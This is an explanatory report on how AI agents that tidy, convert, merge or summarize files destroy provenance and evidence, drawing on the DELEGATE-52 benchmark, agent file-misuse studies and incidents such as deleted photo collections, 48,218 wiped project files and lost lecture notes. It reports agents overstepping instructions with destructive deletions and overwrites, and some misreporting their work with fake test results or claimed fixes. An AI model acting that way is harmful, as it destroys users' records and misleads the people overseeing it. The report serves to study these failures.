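A digital signature can't survive conversion. To sign a document, software computes a hash of the contents and processes it with a secret key that only the signer has. To check the signature, another program computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. A converted file has different bytes, so the old signature doesn't match it, even if every word is the same. Conversion normally keeps a scanned ink signature, because it is only a picture. Someone reading the new file may see a signature in either case and not realize that no one can verify the digital one any more.

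Even saving a file in the same format often changes its hash when nobody has edited a word, because many programs write their own dates and settings into the file. Saving a change can also give the file a new creation date, as it did in eight of the 16 text editor set-ups that Thierry and Müller tested on Linux. These editors write a complete new file before replacing the old one, which protects the text if the computer crashes halfway. The other eight, including Visual Studio Code, wrote to the existing file and left its creation date alone.

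Conversion does harm only when the converted file replaces the original, though. The carpenter's folder would have lost no evidence if the agent had made the PDF and kept the email next to it.

### Merging and removing duplicates

If an agent combines two scanned receipts into one PDF, the result has one name, one creation date and one hash instead of two of each. A reader may still see two receipts on two pages but can't tell whether they arrived together. Merging two people's folders has a similar effect, because the files no longer show whose they were.

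Removing an exact duplicate can erase the evidence of who had a copy and what they used it for. If two partners in a building firm each have the same inspection report about a faulty boiler, and an agent deletes one copy to save space, the firm's files no longer show that both partners had it. Lawyers' document software commonly keeps one copy and a list of everyone who held it. The list takes up almost no space.

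What happened to the carpenter's second quote was worse, because it wasn't an exact duplicate. The agent was right that the two quotes were versions of the same document, but that didn't make either one redundant.

The table gives the usual result of each operation, but some programs behave differently. In *Time for Truth*, Galhuber and Luh (2021) found such exceptions for Windows file dates.

| Operation | Name | Path | Dates | Hash | Data inside the file | Digital signature | Links |
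|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | New | New filename, same folder | Kept | Same | Kept | Still valid | Links to the file can break |
| Move on one disk | Kept | New | Kept | Same | Kept | Still valid | Can break in both directions |
| Move to another disk | Kept | New | Modified date usually kept; creation date new on Linux | Same | Kept | Still valid | Can break in both directions |
| Copy, then delete the original | Kept or new | New | Creation date usually new; modified date depends on the tool | Same | Kept | Still valid | Can break in both directions |
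| Re-save | Kept | Kept | Modified date new; creation date sometimes new | Usually new | Depends on the program | Usually fails | Usually kept |
| Convert and replace | New extension | Often a new folder | New | New | Often partly lost | Lost | Often lost |
| Merge and replace | One for several | One for several | New | New | Often lost | Lost | Often lost |
| Delete an exact duplicate | One copy's lost | One copy's lost | One copy's lost | Same | Kept | Still valid | Links to the deleted copy break |

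### What the Ortega folder can no longer show

A rough way to measure the damage is to count pairs of files that the carpenter kept together. Seven files make 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs, each a sign that two documents belong to the same job. After the tidying, two files are in PDFs, two in Images, one in Spreadsheets and one in Text, and the deleted quote is on its own. Only two pairs remain. The signed quote is still with the worktop email, and the two receipts are together, although the carpenter had separated them by putting one in "paid".

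That is the worst case, because it ignores the parent folder. The agent had access only to "Ortega kitchen", so its new folders are presumably inside it, and the six surviving files still share that name. Six files make 15 pairs, so if sharing a parent folder counts, only the six pairs that included the deleted quote are lost. The 15 would fall to two if the carpenter later gave the same instruction for all of the business's files and the agent put the receipts from every job into a single Images folder. Counting pairs also gives them all equal weight, though nobody is likely to care that the mileage note was next to the worktop email.

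A list of the particular facts is more useful than the count:

| What the folder showed before | Can anyone rebuild it? |
|---|---|
| The invoice number, 0114 | Yes, if the invoice itself includes it |
| The order in which the carpenter took the photographs | Yes, if the phone stored the time in each one |
| That the timber was for Ortega's kitchen, once receipts from all jobs are in one folder | Perhaps, by matching its date and price to the invoice |
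| The email's headers | Only from the original message, if it is still in somebody's mailbox |
| The terms of the revised quote | Only from a backup, or from Ortega's copy if there is one |
| That the carpenter had marked the revised quote "do not use" | Not from the files |
| That the carpenter had put only the hardware receipt in "paid" | Not from the files |

The contents can restore the first two facts with little doubt. The match between the timber receipt and the invoice is less certain, because the carpenter may have fitted two kitchens that month and bought similar timber for both.

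What happened to the revised quote could matter most. Suppose Ortega produces a copy with a lower price and says it was the one they agreed on. The carpenter can still produce the signed quote but can't show from the folder that a revised version ever existed, let alone that the carpenter had already decided against it. The old filename wouldn't have settled the argument, and a court might not have given it much weight, since the carpenter could have typed it at any time and might never have told Ortega about the decision. But it would have supported the carpenter's account, and now the carpenter has only memory to rely on.

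The two facts that nobody can rebuild from the files were notes the carpenter had typed into names: "paid" in a folder name and "do not use" in a file name. Typing such a note into a name is the quickest way to record it, but a name is also the first thing an agent changes when someone asks it to tidy up.

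## How much does content change when a model restructures or summarizes a document?

Most of the words in the Ortega folder survived because the agent did little more than rename and move files. But the carpenter might also ask an agent to split a year's accounts into one file per type of expense, or to combine a dozen scattered notes into a single log. The agent can write a script that copies each line to its new place unchanged. Or the model can read the document and write the new version itself, but then it generates every name and figure afresh and can get any of them wrong.

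Since any rewrite changes the hash, someone has to compare the contents to find the errors.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

The main attempt to measure this kind of damage is DELEGATE-52, a set of tests that Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research describe in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (5,000 tokens is very roughly 3,700 English words), five to ten editing tasks, and some "distractor" documents on related subjects that the model doesn't need.

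Grading edits like these normally takes a lot of work, because an expert has to write out the correct result for every task. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only reversible edits. In one environment, the document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model has to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merge those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference from it is damage.

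The original document is s, and the version that comes back is ŝ. A scoring function, sim(s, ŝ), gives 1 if the two mean the same and 0 if nothing of the original survives. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't refer back to the original. The full test chains ten round trips of two edits each, for 20 edits in total, and each round trip starts from the previous one's output. The score after k edits is RS@k = sim(s, ŝ), where ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips.

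Each field has its own scoring function. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg makes no difference. Laban and colleagues checked each scoring program by deleting parts of a document. If a tenth of the parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 0.9.

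A model could get a perfect score on this test by leaving the document untouched. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 individual edits. The models had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them. In about one case in six, they had done only part of it. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the three that did best and one of the weakest, with scores out of 100:

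| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models were ready. GPT 5.2, the model they used to compare types of documents, did better on repetitive or heavily structured documents than on ordinary prose, which is a concern for people who rely on letters and contracts as evidence.

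The first column comes closest to the case of somebody who asks an agent to restructure a document once, although it covers two edits. The 25% figure, which has had most of the attention, doesn't fit that case. Even a 3% loss matters in accounts. If the score translated directly into entries, which it only roughly does, a ledger of 200 entries would come back with about six missing or wrong.

The damage depends heavily on how varied the edits are. GPT 5.4 scored about 87 after repeating a single pair of edits ten times, but about 67 after a mixture of edits on documents from the same fields. Laban and colleagues also extended some runs to 100 edits, by which point GPT 5.4's score had dropped to 58.7 and was still falling. So a log that an agent rewrites every week, each time in a slightly different way, is at more risk than one it restructured once.

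Scores were lower on longer documents. In a smaller experiment covering five fields, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. When Laban and colleagues removed irrelevant files from the main test, the same model's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. Each test environment had one to five irrelevant files, and real folders usually have far more.

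Image-editing models did much worse than any of the above. The best of nine finished with a score of about 30, though the scoring was different and the tasks included edits such as turning foliage to autumn colours. An agent that straightens a photograph of a receipt with an ordinary image program should leave the figures unchanged. If it uses an image model to "clean up" the photograph, the model draws a new picture and redraws the $1,860 on the timber receipt along with everything else.

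### A few large failures

Most of the damage behind these averages came from occasional large failures rather than gradual wear. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points, and found that these failures caused about 80% or more of the damage, depending on the model. Between these failures, the models often returned the document almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of its runs, and at least one by the end in 38%. For GPT 5.4, the figures were 13.9% and 55%. The stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later, but they weren't noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

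This makes spot checks less useful than people might expect. Suppose an agent restructures 200 documents and badly damages 6.5% of them, or 13. A careful user opens five at random. The chance that all five are fine is 0.935 to the fifth power, or about 71%. So the user will probably conclude that the agent did a good job. (The true rate for one edit should be lower than 6.5%, since that figure covers two, but a lower rate makes the bad documents even harder to find.)

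People can notice missing text more easily than altered text, so the kind of damage also matters. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as ledger entries, before and after the model's edits. If 90 of 100 entries remain and the score is 0.7, they attribute 0.1 of the loss to deletion and 0.2 to corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for the Claude 4.6 models.

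Counting is a crude method because if a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the loss is recorded as corruption. But a second analysis, which sorted individual failures by type, also found that most were corruption. So as models improve, the remaining errors are harder to see. For example, 12 wrong dates in a ledger are harder to notice than 12 missing entries, because the ledger is still the right length.

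Tidying consists largely of splitting, merging and sorting things into categories, which Laban and colleagues also report are harder for models than local changes such as editing strings of text. The effect is tiny, with correlations of about −0.08, so whether a task involves splitting or merging explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. The correlations also come from GPT 5.2 alone, and Laban and colleagues call the result preliminary. The number of operations in one request may matter more. GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks with a single operation and 82.6% on tasks that combined five.

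### Would better tools prevent it?

In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the whole document every time. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four GPT models that could read, write and delete files and run Python. All four scored lower with these tools, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4's score dropped from 71.5 to 68.3.

This is weaker evidence against tools than it seems. The tool for writing files required the complete text of the file, so a model that used it still had to write out the whole document. GPT 4.1 edited this way in 75% of cases and GPT 5.4 in 49%. Many commercial agents have a tool that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone. Laban and colleagues also excluded tasks that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, which are the tasks where tools should help most.

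Microsoft's follow-up to the study, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and cautions against treating its simple set of tools as typical of commercial products. Those points are fair. Microsoft also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools. That's plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much they help.

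Some software developers think the remedy already exists. Danjou argues in *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation* that programmers solved the same problem for human workers about 20 years ago, with programs that automatically check every change to the code. The good results for Python give this some support, since code is the kind of text computers can check most thoroughly.

For a ledger, an agent could count the entries and add up the amounts before and after, which would catch a missing receipt but not a wrong date. The scoring programs in DELEGATE-52 are checks of this kind, and Laban and colleagues had to build a separate one for each field. Nobody has an equivalent test for a letter. Asking a second model to compare the two versions is easier than building a scoring program, but not very reliable. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4, its ratings agreed only moderately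 with the scoring programs (a correlation of 0.63, or 0.47 when the two versions were of similar length). Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

### Order and context in the scores

An archivist would object that DELEGATE-52 measures only loss of content. Its programs are designed to ignore some changes of order, such as a shuffled list of ingredients, and they don't test whether a file keeps its folder, its dates or its place among other files. A model that sorted the Ortega files by type without changing a word would get a perfect score.

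The test also gives models some help with order. A reordered document doesn't show its old order, so Laban and colleagues told the model to record it in a separate file, original_order.csv. They used this sort of bookkeeping extensively. Careful archivists take the same precaution, but ordinary users who ask a model to "tidy this up" mostly don't request it. The scores therefore show how well models restore a document when told to keep the information they'll need.

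### Newer agents and Office files

The models in DELEGATE-52 are already out of date. The version of GPT 4o that Laban and colleagues tested scored 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. If progress has continued at a similar rate, current models should do considerably better on the same tasks.

Later tests have used different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that agents still damage files. The tests use Office documents, which are closer to what people keep on their computers than the plain text in DELEGATE-52. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three agents, WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, on 170 editing jobs involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents. Each job came with a list of what had to change and what had to stay the same. Depending on the agent, 92% to 100% of the results were valid files, but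 none met all the conditions.

None of the 510 attempts passed, probably as much because the conditions were strict as because the agents were weak. The individual failures are more informative. In some, a spreadsheet cell showed the new value but had lost the formula that produced it. If the carpenter's invoice adds up labour and materials with a formula, replacing the formula with a typed number keeps the price but removes the evidence of how the carpenter arrived at it. In others, the agent updated a deadline but left out a condition that still applied to it.

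*DocOps* (2026), another test of agents on complex documents, also found that edits looked right where the agent made them but did damage elsewhere. Agents lost track of the order of pages or sheets, of hidden sheets, and of which items in one document corresponded to items in another. They also broke formulas, headings and bookmarks. The most common problem was accepting a result because it looked plausible, without checking whether it worked.

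Some of the damage comes from how agents open and edit the files. A Word document is a zip archive of XML files. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unzipped the document, edited the XML directly and zipped it up again. Even when the edit was correct, this could leave references inside the document that no longer matched. Word might then refuse to open the file, or open it and discard the changes without warning. In the second case, the agent would report a correction that the document on disk didn't contain.

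### Asking for less than a rewrite

Asking a model for only small changes protects a document's meaning less than it should. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took essays that people had written in 2021, along with comments from human experts, and had models revise the essays. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the text enough to shift its meaning significantly. People revising the same essays made smaller and more varied changes, while the models' changes all moved the essays in much the same direction.

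The comparison relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning but also reflect its style, so part of the shift may be a change of tone. Tone can still matter when a document is used as evidence. If Ortega sends an angry, ungrammatical complaint about the worktop and an agent corrects it while filing it, the new version is no longer what Ortega wrote, and a reader might take it for a mild query.

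Explicitly telling a model to leave everything else alone seems to help. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) studied the repair of faulty computer code, where models often changed more than the repair required, though the result still passed its tests. When the prompt told open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to preserve the rest of the code, they made fewer unnecessary changes and got more repairs right. The effect may not be as large for letters and contracts, but the instruction takes only one sentence to add.

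### What summaries leave out

DELEGATE-52 does not test summarization, because its method needs edits that a perfect model could reverse, and nobody can rebuild a document from its summary. A summary always loses content, and how much that matters depends on what it leaves out and whether anyone will need it later.

Suppose the email about the worktop contains two messages. On 3 April Ortega writes that the laminate was fine, but that the carpenter can use oak if it adds no more than $300. Two days later the carpenter replies that the oak should add about $280. An agent summarizes the exchange as "Client agreed to an oak worktop for $280 extra."

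The summary is good enough for anyone who only wants to know which worktop to order. But if the oak ends up adding $340, the two of them will argue about Ortega's $300 limit and the carpenter's "about", both of which the summary omits. It also leaves out that Ortega was reluctant, and that the carpenter gave the $280 price two days after Ortega wrote. A reader would probably assume that Ortega had seen that price and accepted it, which the emails don't show.

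Qualifications, objections, dates and the names of speakers are easy to cut from a summary because the main point seems clear without them, but they are also what people argue about afterwards. Whoever writes the summary, whether a model or a person, has to guess which questions a later reader will ask, much as someone who re-sorts papers by subject has to guess which subjects will matter.

Models may also have their own tendency to tone down disagreement. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had people write essays answering a question. Heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The experiment tested people writing with a model's help, so it doesn't show what happens in summaries. But if models have the same tendency when they summarize a meeting, an objection raised by one director is the kind of thing the minutes would leave out.

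A summary can also miss things because the model never received them. A program usually extracts the text from an Office document before the model receives it, and the model can't summarize or warn anyone about what the extraction drops. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested this in October 2026 on four chat assistants and four coding agents, with requests such as summarizing a report or finding a value in it. With files designed to make the extraction silently omit something, four of the eight systems, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, gave misleading answers in all ten trials. Claude Code and Google's Antigravity were the most resistant overall, but each failed completely on one type of file.

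Since the files were built to mislead, the results don't show how often this happens with ordinary ones. But ordinary files also contain material that a simple extraction can miss, such as comments and tracked changes, and people often put their objections there. The coding agents also chose their tools separately on each run, so they could process the same file differently each time. An agent might summarize a contract correctly on one run and leave out a clause on the next.

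### A summary beside its source, or instead of it

As with a converted file, these errors do little harm while the source still exists. A summary kept next to the email works like an archivist's finding aid. Anyone who doubts it can read the original, so a bad summary does little more than waste some time.

If the agent deletes the email and keeps only the summary, the same errors become permanent, and nobody can find out whether there are any. To check that a summary is accurate, someone has to compare it with the source. Even a perfect summary would be a poor replacement, because its provenance is different. The email is something Ortega and the carpenter wrote in 2025 while they were agreeing on the work. The summary is something a model wrote in 2026 about their agreement, and it is evidence mainly of what the model produced. (American courts draw a similar line in Rule 1006 of the Federal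 Rules of Evidence, which allows summaries of bulky records but requires the originals or duplicates to be available to the other side.)

If an agent splits a ledger by category and keeps the original, a critical failure loses the user an hour of work. If it overwrites the original, the user may have lost the only correct version, and will probably find out much later, when somebody asks about a missing entry.

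Keeping the source is only partial protection, because people stop reading it. People can easily mistake a summary named "Worktop Agreement" for the agreement itself, especially after somebody moves it to another folder. An agent may later summarize the summary, or a user may delete a long email thread because a short version exists. A clear label would prevent most of this, such as a first line giving the source file's name, the summary's date and the fact that a model wrote it. But an agent could later rename or move the source, leaving the label pointing to a file that is no longer there.

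## How do agents lose or overwrite files, and do people notice?

The agent that tidied the Ortega folder did more or less what it set out to do. Agents also accidentally delete the wrong folder or overwrite a file that somebody needed. Most public evidence of these accidents comes from people who complained about them.

### A collection of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of AI agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) It covers 290 public reports of misuse, mostly by coding agents, between February 2024 and March 2026. GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs, supplied 205 of the reports. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of security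 flaws (11).

The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the rest into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack the user), and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They also reviewed its output by hand. With that much human checking, the agent's labels are probably good enough for categories this broad.

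The figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table leaves out reports that didn't give the relevant information, and the percentages are rounded.

| Question | What Zhong and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets such as passwords (17%) |
| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened (68%), recognized the harm and apologized (21%), misreported what had happened (11%) |
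| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%), never (8%) |
| Could the user undo the harm? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only partly or not at all (40%) |

Agents did harm slightly more often by writing to files than by deleting them, though people worry mostly about deletion. They replaced working code with placeholders or real data with generated data, or cut files to zero bytes. This damage is harder to see than a deletion.

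In 42% of the reports, the harm also reached files outside the project the agent was working on, and about a third of those cases involved the user's own files. Coding agents usually run with all the permissions of the person who starts them, so a mistake can affect anything that person could delete.

### Who notices the damage

Agents mostly didn't notice when they lost or overwrote files, partly because the model receives only the text that a command returns, and a successful deletion usually returns none. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

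Agents are better at catching destructive changes when they can see what their commands did. Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, using an experimental file system that listed what each command had changed. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the task.

The study uses the word "lie" for the 11%, which covers agents that claimed to have fixed bugs they hadn't fixed, produced fake test results or made up steps for recovering the files. "Misreport" seems safer, since a false statement doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone. Either way, a user can't rely on the agent's closing message to find out whether anything went wrong.

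The finding that 83% of users noticed immediately is weak evidence that people usually notice lost files, because people have to notice a loss before they can report it. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases that users never noticed, and these typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. Someone who lost an ordinary file and never found out would have had nothing to post, so the study could hardly have included them.

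Programmers also get an early warning that other people don't, because a program often stops working within minutes if an agent deletes part of it. Deleting a receipt from a folder causes no such failure. But Zhong and colleagues note that deleted code can also go unnoticed when the error messages disappear along with it.

### Why agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues traced each of the 290 reports to the model, the program around it or the user, and often to more than one of these. The model contributed to 168 of the reports.

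In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal. Some of these cases resemble tidying, such as agents that deleted files when the user had asked them to archive or rename them. In 50, the model pursued the right goal but did more than the user asked. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. In another 27, the model took the right approach but made a technical error, for example with the quotation marks in a command, which can make a deletion target a whole drive.

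Models also failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. Sometimes they ignored the instructions, but in 28 reports the instruction was no longer in the text the model was given. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long session the surrounding program condenses the earlier conversation, and a warning typed at the start can be lost. A more capable model wouldn't fix this by itself. If the carpenter begins a long job with "leave the paid folder alone", the model may no longer have that instruction three hours later.

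The surrounding program contributed to the problem in 218 reports, more than the model did. In 130 of them, its rules about which files the agent could use were too rigid. Loose rules permit damage, but users turn off rules that are strict enough to block ordinary work. One person switched off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The count of problems involving the program may be inflated because most of the reports come from a site for reporting software faults.

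User approval was a factor in 105 cases. In 80 of these, actions went ahead without anyone reviewing them, often because the user had turned off the approval prompts. A session can produce hundreds of prompts, and people get tired of them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command, but the user couldn't tell what it would do to the files.

Tidying makes both problems worse. If an agent asked about each file in a folder of 2,200, nobody would read all 2,200 prompts. If it wrote one script and asked once, the user would be approving 2,200 changes based on a few lines of code.

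### The Davidov photographs

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organize the desktop on his wife's computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the request included deleting temporary Office files.

While reorganizing the photographs, the agent ran a script to delete a folder it thought was empty. The folder held the existing photo collection, including everything Davidov's wife had taken on her camera over 15 years. *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* (Landymore) includes a screenshot of the agent admitting the mistake. The photographs weren't in the computer's trash, and at first Davidov couldn't find them in iCloud either. He recovered them after Apple's support staff told him about an iCloud feature that restores an earlier state.

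All of this comes from Davidov's own account and his screenshot, and the AI Incident Database describes the deletion as alleged. But the mistake is believable, because removing empty folders is a normal last step in tidying, and the carpenter's agent also removed the empty "paid" folder.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The largest of the three losses happened in September 2026 to a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Windows. The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer told the agent to change only the copy.

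The fullest description comes from Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other locations on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted what they led to, which was the live project.

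The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The agent warned the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished. The script deleted more than 450 live files a second, too fast for anyone to step in.

Nothing seems to have saved these files. The script also damaged the project's version history, which a program called Git kept in a folder on the same disk. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The story comes from a Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* mentions that the poster has since deleted it, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss.

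### Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a constitutional scholar at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted the syllabus for the course he was teaching and a full year of class notes from 2023.

Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) describes the screenshot Baude posted on 6 November. In it, Claude reported the deletion before Baude had noticed, said it hadn't yet tried to repair the damage, and asked whether Baude would restore the files from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, shared the story as a public service announcement.

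Baude is a credible witness, but the evidence is again one person's post. Cross points out that nobody has disclosed which model was involved or how it had access to the files, so it is still unclear why a job about page numbers involved deleting anything.

In the two cases that ended well, a cloud service outside the agent's control had kept a copy of the files. The third case did not end well, and the only history there was on the same disk as the files.

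### What recovery brings back

When people say they recovered lost files, they usually mean that they got the contents back, which doesn't always include the files' history. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a user describes losing a project and its Git history, then spending a few hours guiding an agent through its own saved logs. They recovered most of the files in full, but at that stage the history of who had changed what, and when, was still missing. That may not matter much for a program that still runs, but if a contract went through six drafts, its history could be what the parties are arguing about.

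### Is there a measured rate?

Zhong and colleagues counted reports, not tasks, so their data can't show how often an agent will damage something in a folder of records. The agents they studied have millions of users. Even if there were only one million, 158 incidents in a little over two years would be one for every 6,300 users. That is too low as an estimate of accidents, since most people who lose a file don't report it on GitHub.

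Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and OpenAI's Codex for 61. We also can't rank the products by these counts, because the difference could simply reflect how many people use each one and where they complain.

The study also includes 112 routine tasks, on which agents succeeded 99% of the time. This is its closest figure to an accident rate, but it measures success at the task, not damage to other files. The sample is also small for estimating how often accidents happen. Even if an agent did 112 jobs without harming a file, its true accident rate could still be 2.7%, because an agent with that rate would complete 112 jobs without an accident about one time in 20. At that rate, an office that gave the agent one job every working day would have six or seven accidents a year.

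DELEGATE-52 measures the rate of errors in text that a model rewrites, but not how often agents lose files. Measuring file loss properly would require a large random sample of ordinary tidying jobs, with a full list of the files before and after each one.

### Which losses get reported

Online complaints can make the harm agents do look rarer and more severe than it is. Suppose agents tidy 10,000 folders. They delete five of them, and in 1,000 they erase a folder name that meant something to the owner. Four of the five people whose folders were deleted complain online, but none of the 1,000 do. A researcher who collects these complaints might reasonably conclude that agents rarely do harm but that the harm is terrible when they do, although agents did some harm in about a tenth of the folders.

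The three cases above show another kind of selection. In each, the agent admitted what it had done, but agents did so in only 21% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell. A screenshot of an agent's admission makes a good post, so these cases get shared more than the more common ones, in which the agent carries on and says nothing.

Selection biases the 40% figure for permanent harm in both directions. People who quickly undo a deletion have little reason to report it, which pushes the figure up. People who never notice a loss don't report it either, and because they never recover what they lost, their absence pushes the figure down. Most reports also come from programmers, who tend to use version control and can often restore a file with one command. A sole trader with a laptop probably has worse protection, unless the folder syncs to a cloud service.

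Dramatic losses still matter, and they have continued with newer models. Tom's Hardware reported two in August 2026. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the folder with all of the user's files for a temporary backup. The other report was headlined *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

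### How developers have responded

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a thread on Google's forum, the user Saw_Moe complained that an agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had deleted a week's work. The reply included an apology, a statement that staff had passed the matter to internal teams, and a recommendation to file a bug report, but no information about how often this happens.

Anthropic has added a prompt to Cowork that appears before permanent deletions. It might have saved the Davidov photographs, although a person who believes a folder is empty could easily click "Allow". The prompt also doesn't address overwriting, the more common kind of harm in the 290 reports. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files the agent's commands can reach. According to Antipov, it doesn't work on Windows unless the user installs WSL2, a Linux layer. A sandbox also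 can't protect the files inside it, and an agent that tidies a folder needs permission to change the files there.

These measures are meant for accidents that somebody would recognize as accidents, and losing the carpenter's revised quote or the "paid" folder would not look like one. Baude learned what was missing after he came back from lunch, while Dropbox still had the files. The carpenter may not find out until the dispute with Ortega, and by then the files may be unrecoverable, because cloud services generally keep deleted files for only a limited time.

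## Will a court accept records that an agent has reorganized?

Suppose Ortega refuses to pay and the carpenter sues. An American court would probably admit most of what is left in the folder, because it takes only a little evidence that a document is genuine for a jury to see it. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, would still decide how much weight to give the document, and tidying usually does its harm at that stage.

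The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets out the rules as they stood on 1 December 2024. They apply only in federal courts, but most states' rules follow them closely. A dispute over a kitchen would normally go to a state court. Small claims courts often relax or ignore the rules of evidence.

### Authentication

Under Rule 901, whoever offers a document must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. The judge doesn't have to be convinced. Capra (2024), a law professor who drafts amendments for the judiciary's committee on evidence rules, calls this standard "mild".

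The simplest way to meet them is testimony. The carpenter can tell the court, "This is my photograph of the timber yard's receipt," and that is normally enough, whatever the file is called now. The party offering a document can also rely on its appearance and contents, taken together with the circumstances, which could include the old name, IMG_2043.jpg, and the folder the file was in. The agent removed both when it tidied the files, but the photograph still shows the receipt.

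The rules let a party authenticate a document at least 20 years old by showing that its condition raises no suspicion and that it was in a place where, if authentic, it would likely be. Finding a 2004 letter from a neighbour about a boundary in a folder called "House purchase" would support its authenticity, but finding it in a "PDFs" folder that an agent created last week would not. This method matters most when nobody who remembers the letter is still alive.

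Courts have often accepted converted files. In *United States v. Gagliardi* (2007), the prosecution offered online chats pasted into word-processing files, and the defendant objected that the government could have edited them. A federal appeals court upheld their admission because an informant and an FBI agent had testified that the copies were accurate.

A federal judge in Nebraska reached the opposite result that same year in *United States v. Jackson*. An undercover officer had again pasted chats into a Word document, but parts of the conversations were missing, and by the time of the case somebody had wiped the computer that held the originals. The judge excluded the document. The carpenter's PDF of the worktop email looks more like the first case if the conversion was faithful, and more like *Jackson* if the agent dropped a message from the thread and then deleted the original.

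Keeping the original also lets someone settle a dispute about a copy. In a 2019 Oregon Court of Appeals case, a neighbour had given police a DVD of what he said were recordings of a confrontation. The defendant asked for time for an expert to compare the DVD's metadata with the metadata on the camera's memory card. The trial judge refused, and the jury saw the copies. The appeals court described the defendant's attack on the chain of custody as a tactical decision.

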